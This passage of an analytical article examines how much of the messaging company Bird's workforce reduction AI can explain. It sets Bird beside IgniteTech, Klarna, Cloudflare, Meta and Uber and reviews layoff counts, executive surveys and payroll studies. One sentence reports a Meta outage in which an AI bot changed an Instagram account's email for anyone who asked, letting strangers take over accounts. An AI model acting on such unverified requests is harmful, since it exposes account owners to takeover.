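The best evidence for Vis's account is that the workforce has halved again since February 2025, when Bird had already undone most of its over-hiring. Its 120 employees now run texts, email, WhatsApp, phone calls, a marketing product and a platform for AI agents, whereas in 2018 the company needed nearly 200 people to run a much simpler messaging business. EBITDA rose by at least 74% in 2025 while the workforce shrank. The steepest proportional fall also came when AI agents were improving quickly and Bird was using them in its own operations.

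But Bird also moved most of its operations out of Amsterdam at this time, so relocation could explain the timing just as well. The higher profit doesn't show that AI was responsible either, because any company that cuts its payroll and keeps its customers becomes more profitable. As movetheneedle.news noted, Bird's announcement doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI.

Companies have also made cuts of this size without AI. Elon Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that Twitter had gone from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500, a drop of roughly 80% in six months. The site kept running, although it lost many advertisers. Twitter's remaining engineers had almost none of the AI tools that Bird's engineers have now.

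Any estimate of AI's share is rough and has to be made period by period. The price cut explains the dismissal of the 90 salespeople at least as well as AI does, so AI might account for 0 to 20 of those jobs. In February 2025 Vis named AI as one of several reasons for cutting 120 jobs, so it might account for 30 to 60 of them. Another 120 people have left since then, most of them outside an announced round of layoffs. AI probably helped Bird manage without replacing them, so it might account for 40 to 80 of those jobs.

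That gives a total of 70 to 160 people, or 8% to 18% of the fall from 1,000 to 120. These numbers are judgements, and Bird's internal records could show that they are too low. Someone who trusts Vis's account more might put the total at 250. To get to 500, they would have to argue that AI replaced people who left before it could do their jobs.

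## How other job cuts credited to AI turned out

Several other companies have made deep job cuts since 2023 and given AI as a reason. The earliest cuts are now two or three years old, long enough to see how the businesses did and whether they hired people back.

### IgniteTech replaced its staff and then grew

IgniteTech's chief executive, Eric Vaughan, replaced nearly 80% of his employees between early 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025) bases that share on headcount figures that Fortune reviewed, because Vaughan would say only that he had replaced hundreds of people.

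This is close to Bird's reduction in percentage terms, but the people at IgniteTech lost their jobs because they wouldn't use AI, and Vaughan hired others in their place. He had tried training them first. On Mondays, employees in every department could work only on AI projects, not on customer calls or budgets. This took up a fifth of the payroll. Some employees refused. Technical staff resisted most, often by pointing out what the tools couldn't do, while marketing and sales staff were keen.

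IgniteTech finished 2024 with an EBITDA margin near 75%, above Bird's 64% to 68% in 2025. Vaughan gave no margin for earlier years, so it isn't clear how much AI added. Although IgniteTech had rebuilt itself around AI with staff who believed in it, its headcount was growing again by early 2026, and it was recruiting in every function from finance to support.

Vaughan told Lichtenberg that he did not recommend replacing 80% of a workforce. But in June 2026, *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (Stoller, 2026) quoted him as saying that if he had to do it over again, he would have started with the replacements.

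### Klarna halved its staff, mostly without layoffs

Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is a better test of whether AI can replace people. Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, its workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000 while its quarterly revenue rose from $433 million to $903 million, Computer Weekly reported. Quarterly revenue per employee therefore rose from about $79,000 to at least $301,000.

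Klarna did this largely through attrition. Going from 5,500 employees to 3,000 in three years takes a net loss of about 18% a year, not much more than the roughly 15% that a technology company might lose anyway. So a company can nearly halve its workforce in three years with few layoffs, as long as it can do without the people who leave.

AI's part in this is clearest in customer service. Klarna told Lichtenberg that its AI assistant had reduced the work left for human agents from the equivalent of roughly 3,000 full-time jobs to 2,300, and later to 2,200. By late 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. But the agents worked for outside firms that Klarna pays by volume, so this reduction doesn't appear in Klarna's own headcount, and the firms moved the first 700 agents to other clients. The 2,500 or more employees who left Klarna must mostly have done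 other jobs, and it is much less clear how much of their work AI took over.

Klarna is also the standard example of a company that regretted its AI cuts. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* reported that after complaints about poor support, Klarna was looking for people to do customer service from home, especially students, people in rural areas and devoted users. Klarna says its contractor rehired two people for a pilot. It may have hired more since, but two people out of 2,200 are too few to call a reversal.

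The complaints may still have been justified. An analyst told Customer Experience Dive that customers got generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna replied that satisfaction had not dropped and was about as high as for human agents. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the assistant probably gets the easy questions and so should score higher than human agents, who get the rest.

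Tech.co also traced Klarna's AI strategy back to 2022, when the company laid off about 700 employees. Computer Weekly reports that Klarna began using ChatGPT's business version in 2023, so AI is unlikely to have been the reason for those layoffs. Tech.co may have confused the 700 employees with the 700 outsourced agents. As with Bird, people later credited AI with job cuts that came too early for AI to have caused them.

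Klarna still plans to reduce its headcount. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, expects it to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, according to *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026).

### Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs because of how much AI it used

Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, cut more than 1,100 jobs in 2026. *Building for the future*, the founders' letter to staff, gave AI as the main reason. Cloudflare's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months, and employees in engineering, finance, marketing and human resources were running thousands of agent sessions a day. The founders wrote that the cuts were "not a cost-cutting exercise", and Vis had said almost exactly the same about Bird's cuts in February 2025.

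A 600% increase means employees used AI seven times as much as before, but it doesn't show how much work they finished with it. Someone who runs seven agent sessions instead of one may be doing seven times as much work, or may have needed seven attempts at the same task. The number of customer problems solved per employee would have been better evidence.

The founders also wanted to cut only once, so that the remaining staff wouldn't have to worry about another round. That is considerate, but it means guessing how many people AI will make unnecessary. Departing employees got the equivalent of their base pay through the end of 2026, so most of the savings will come in 2027. It is too early to know whether Cloudflare guessed correctly.

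### Meta planned much deeper cuts and stopped

In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives drew up a plan to cut many teams by as much as 60%. Under the plan, called Project OT (Organization Transformation), small groups of employees would supervise AI agents that did much of the daily work. Katie Paul reported the plan for Reuters from internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

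The 60% included people whom Meta would move to other teams, so Meta never planned to lay off 60% of the company. But its human resources department expected more layoffs than in 2022 and 2023, when the company laid off 25% of its staff. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, suspects that Meta intended to lay off 30% to 40%. The first round was due in May and the second in November.

On 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second round of layoffs. Hours later, on 20 May, Meta laid off about 10% of its employees in the first round. Reuters reported that employees were by then in "open revolt" because they believed the company was trying to replace them. Arise TV reported that internal data also showed the agents weren't producing the expected gains. According to Outlook Business, Meta described Project OT as scenario planning and said it had redeployed thousands of people to AI teams.

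Even the smaller cuts caused trouble. Orosz writes that some teams shrank by 30% to 40% and struggled with their workload, and that others lost engineers who knew how critical systems worked when Meta moved them to labelling data for AI training. Orosz also links the upheaval to a series of outages. In one, anyone could take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change its email address. A fully staffed team could have made the same mistake, though it might have noticed sooner.

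Meta has far more money and AI expertise than Bird, and in the first half of 2026 it couldn't get agents to do enough work to justify its plan. That makes it less likely that similar agents were the main reason Bird could halve its workforce between March 2025 and September 2026. But Bird had an easier task, because its business was much smaller and most of its data was on one platform.

### Uber made a similar cut without mentioning AI

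In September 2026 Uber announced that it would cut 10% of its workforce, roughly 3,700 of 36,600 employees. Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* noted that Uber did not give AI as a reason. In a memo, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi blamed layers of management and "micro-teams", in which a manager oversees only one or two people. Uber was also relocating teams and ending remote work for about 99% of employees.

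Vis could have said much of this. Bird also moved jobs between countries and restricted working from home, and Khosrowshahi's hope that people would spend more time "building rather than coordinating" is the main argument for versatile employees without the mention of AI. Uber cut the same percentage of its jobs as Meta did in May, so the size of a cut is weak evidence of whether AI was behind it.

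### AI washing

Applied to layoffs, "AI washing" means crediting AI with job cuts that a company made for other reasons. Techzine suspected Bird of it in 2024. Julie Averill, a former executive at the clothing company Lululemon, also describes "AI wishing", managers' belief that they can solve a problem by waving AI at it. *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026) mentions both terms.

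Wishing and washing look the same when the cuts are announced, but they should turn out differently. If the chief executive was wishing, the work still needs doing, so the company has to rehire when the AI falls short. Washing creates no need to rehire, because the company no longer needed those jobs anyway. Bird has shown no sign of large-scale rehiring, which is evidence against wishing but not against washing.

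A chief executive can have several reasons to credit job cuts to AI. Doing so suggests that the company is ahead of its competitors, whereas saying that it hired too many people, as Vis did in 2022, means admitting a mistake. Crediting AI can also hide the fact that the company didn't have much of a plan. In *The AI layoff trap*, Stoller (2026) quotes the head of human resources at a large American company saying of its recent layoffs, "We didn't have a lot of strategic intent".

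Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, found that managers expected both AI investment and job cuts to make their companies more valuable. But Tangermann (2026) reported in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* that share prices barely moved on average when companies announced such layoffs. Managers still have a motive to announce them, since they act on what they expect. Bird has no public share price, but it publicised its smaller workforce in the same announcement as its new financing.

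The motive is stronger for companies that sell AI, because their own cuts can serve as advertising. Potential buyers will be more interested in AI tools if the seller appears to rely on them. Bird also launched its platform for AI agents in that announcement, and Cloudflare's founders called the company "our own most demanding customer" for the AI tools it sells.

AI can also cause job cuts without doing anyone's work, if a company reduces its payroll to pay for chips and data centres. CBS News reported in spring 2026 that some technology companies were moving money from staff to AI. Those companies can truthfully say they cut jobs because of AI. Bird is unlikely to have cut jobs for this reason, since its total costs fell in 2025.

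#### Companies can also understate AI's role

Some chief executives have good reasons to say less about AI than they could. Meta's employees revolted when they concluded that AI was meant to replace them, and Ma argues that cuts linked to AI turn the remaining staff against it, which makes the tools less useful. A company that wants its employees to teach an agent how they do their jobs therefore has good reason to attribute cuts to layers of management instead. So Uber's silence about AI doesn't prove that AI played no part in its cuts.

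A company that shrinks through attrition may not have to give a reason at all.

### How many job cuts employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. Its latest report, from 3 December, is Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The table's AI figure for November comes from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, and those for May and October come from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

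| 2026 | Announced cuts | Blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts was 7% in January, according to eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026), and 26% in the April report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The total attributed to AI for the first 11 months was 2.6 times the 54,694 that the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025) gave for the same months of 2025. AI became a much more common explanation even though employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall.

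The monthly swings are too large to reflect changes in what AI can do. The number of cuts blamed on AI fell by 97% between May and October, although the models did not get worse. A few large employers can shift the total. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, which CFi.CN links to automation. Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Procter & Gamble's four-year plan may therefore account for more than half of November's AI total.

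Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, saw a real change in November. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reported that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too, and tying it to long-term plans. If that continues for several months, it will be harder to dismiss as the effect of one announcement.

The method can't show whether AI caused a cut. As Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) pointed out, the count reflects the reasons employers give and is not an independent measure. It would include every case of AI washing and miss every company that cut jobs because of AI without saying so. It also includes planned cuts, some of which employers will change, and leaves out people who resign and aren't replaced.

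Such a count can miss much of a reduction like Bird's. Most of Bird's cuts were in Europe, so they would hardly appear in American figures. If they did, whoever compiled the figures would have to choose between AI and relocation as the reason for the 120 job cuts of February 2025, because Vis gave both. More than a third of Bird's reduction also happened outside its announced rounds.

Lichtenberg reported that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs had found 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. Challenger's total since 2023, excluding November, is about 193,000. The totals are close, but this is only mildly reassuring because both depend on what companies say in public.

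### What surveys and payroll records show

#### Most executives see no effect on jobs

Executives have much less to gain from exaggerating in a survey. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own firms between November 2025 and January 2026. They recruited most of the executives through central banks, which don't pay participants, and the answers don't affect any firm's share price.

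More than 90% of the executives said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% saw no effect on sales per employee. Although 69% of the firms used AI, many may have used it very little. The executives themselves averaged only an hour and a half a week.

Tangermann reported these results in August 2026, when they were at least seven months old. The survey ended before May, the record month for AI-attributed cuts, and agents have improved a lot since. But it covers February 2024 and February 2025, when Bird made its cuts and AI had apparently made no difference to staffing at nine out of ten firms.

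The executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. About 60% expected no effect, and around 5% expected a reduction of more than 5%, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. *Firm data on AI*, the online library Altiorem's summary of the survey, adds that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If the executives are right, even a complete count of layoffs would miss most of the reduction.

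#### Some employers restored the jobs they cut

Colacurcio cites an April 2026 study by the staffing company Robert Half, in which three in ten employers had cut positions after introducing AI and later restored them. This seems to contradict the survey of executives, fewer than 10% of whom reported any effect on employment. Both findings could be correct, since a firm that cuts ten jobs and restores ten can truthfully report no change. The two surveys probably also reached different kinds of employers.

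The finding also doesn't show how many jobs came back. An employer that cut 700 positions and restored two would count the same as one that restored all 700. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits from the message that they cut too many jobs, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

Colacurcio runs Syndio, a software company that did something similar on a smaller scale. In May 2026 it eliminated some roles and gave the remaining employees broader ones, with more responsibility and a quota. Colacurcio had assumed they would accept because the job market was weak. Several resigned within a few months, and in August Syndio rehired a labour economist it had let go. Bird also risks losing its versatile employees.

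#### Young employees in exposed jobs

Payroll records show whom companies employ, whatever reasons executives give for job cuts. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The study estimated that generative AI had reduced the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16%, relative to less exposed ones.

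The researchers also accounted for shocks that affect a whole firm. Suppose a company that hired too many people cuts a third of its staff in every job. The numbers of young programmers and young warehouse staff both fall by a third, so comparing them shows no effect of AI. If the number of young programmers falls by a third and the number of young warehouse staff by a tenth, the difference may be due to AI. This comparison would be the most useful one for Bird, and it would require headcount by job for each year.

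*Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated that employment in this age group was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. The gap seems to have grown, if the two studies measured it in the same way.

Yotzov and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard, by contrast, found almost no effect of AI chatbots on employment or earnings in Denmark as of 2024. The Danish data are older, and the study measured effects on workers and workplaces in general. A large effect on a small group can be hard to see in a total. If 5% of a company's employees are young people in exposed jobs and their number falls by 16%, that alone shrinks the workforce by only 0.8%.

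Freelancers may have felt the effect earlier. In another study that Yotzov and colleagues cite, demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% after ChatGPT appeared, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. Layoff counts don't include this kind of loss, because a company that stops ordering translations from freelancers doesn't lay anyone off.

#### Goldman Sachs expects the larger effect later

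Goldman Sachs also estimates AI's net effect on employment, which should include jobs that companies never filled. Lichtenberg reported that, as of June 2026, the bank's model estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected American industries, with losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Wilkins (2026) noted in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that the bank, in an August report, called the effects clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

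AI has also created jobs. Goldman's economists estimate that construction employment connected with data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the normal trend in construction. This figure isn't comparable with the 208,000 layoffs, because the layoff count leaves out attrition and hiring freezes, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished. The construction jobs are also little help to salespeople laid off by a software company in Amsterdam.

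Goldman has forecast that AI could displace one in 11 workers. Its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A month later, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman expected another year of little hiring or firing. If Briggs is right, AI's effect on jobs will be larger in the next recession, and harder to measure because companies will also be cutting jobs for ordinary reasons.

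### How unusual Bird is

The next table compares Bird with the other companies, including the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its staff in early 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta May Cut Up to 20% of Staff as AI Investments Accelerate*.

| Company | Reduction | Period | Role given to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 88% | 2022 to 2026 | One of several reasons from 2024 on |
| IgniteTech | Nearly 80% replaced | 2023 to early 2024 | Staff refused to use it |
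| Klarna | At least 45% | 2022 to 2025 | Took on work of people who left |
| Block | Nearly half | Early 2026 | A reason for the cut |
| Cloudflare | More than 1,100 jobs | 2026 | Main reason |
| Meta | About 10% | May 2026 | Part of a larger plan to use agents |
| Uber | 10% | September 2026 | None given |

Bird shrank in a fairly typical way. Like Klarna, it lost many people through attrition, and like Uber, it changed where its teams worked and who could work from home. It is in one of the few industries where Goldman sees an effect from AI, and companies most often try to automate sales, marketing and customer support.

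IgniteTech is the only other company in the table whose proportional reduction came close to Bird's, and it refilled the jobs. Bird's reduction was larger than most partly because the company is small and the cuts took place over more than four years. A company with 800 employees can halve its staff by dropping a few products and closing some offices, while Meta would have to lay off tens of thousands of people.

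AI can plausibly explain only a small part of Bird's reduction, but even that part is unusually large. The estimate of 70 to 160 jobs equals 16% to 36% of the roughly 450 people who worked there at the start of February 2024. Only about one in 20 of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to reduce their workforce by more than 5% over three years. As a small software company that controls its own platform, Bird may be far ahead of most companies in using AI. But Meta's experience in May suggests that the lower end of the estimate is more likely.
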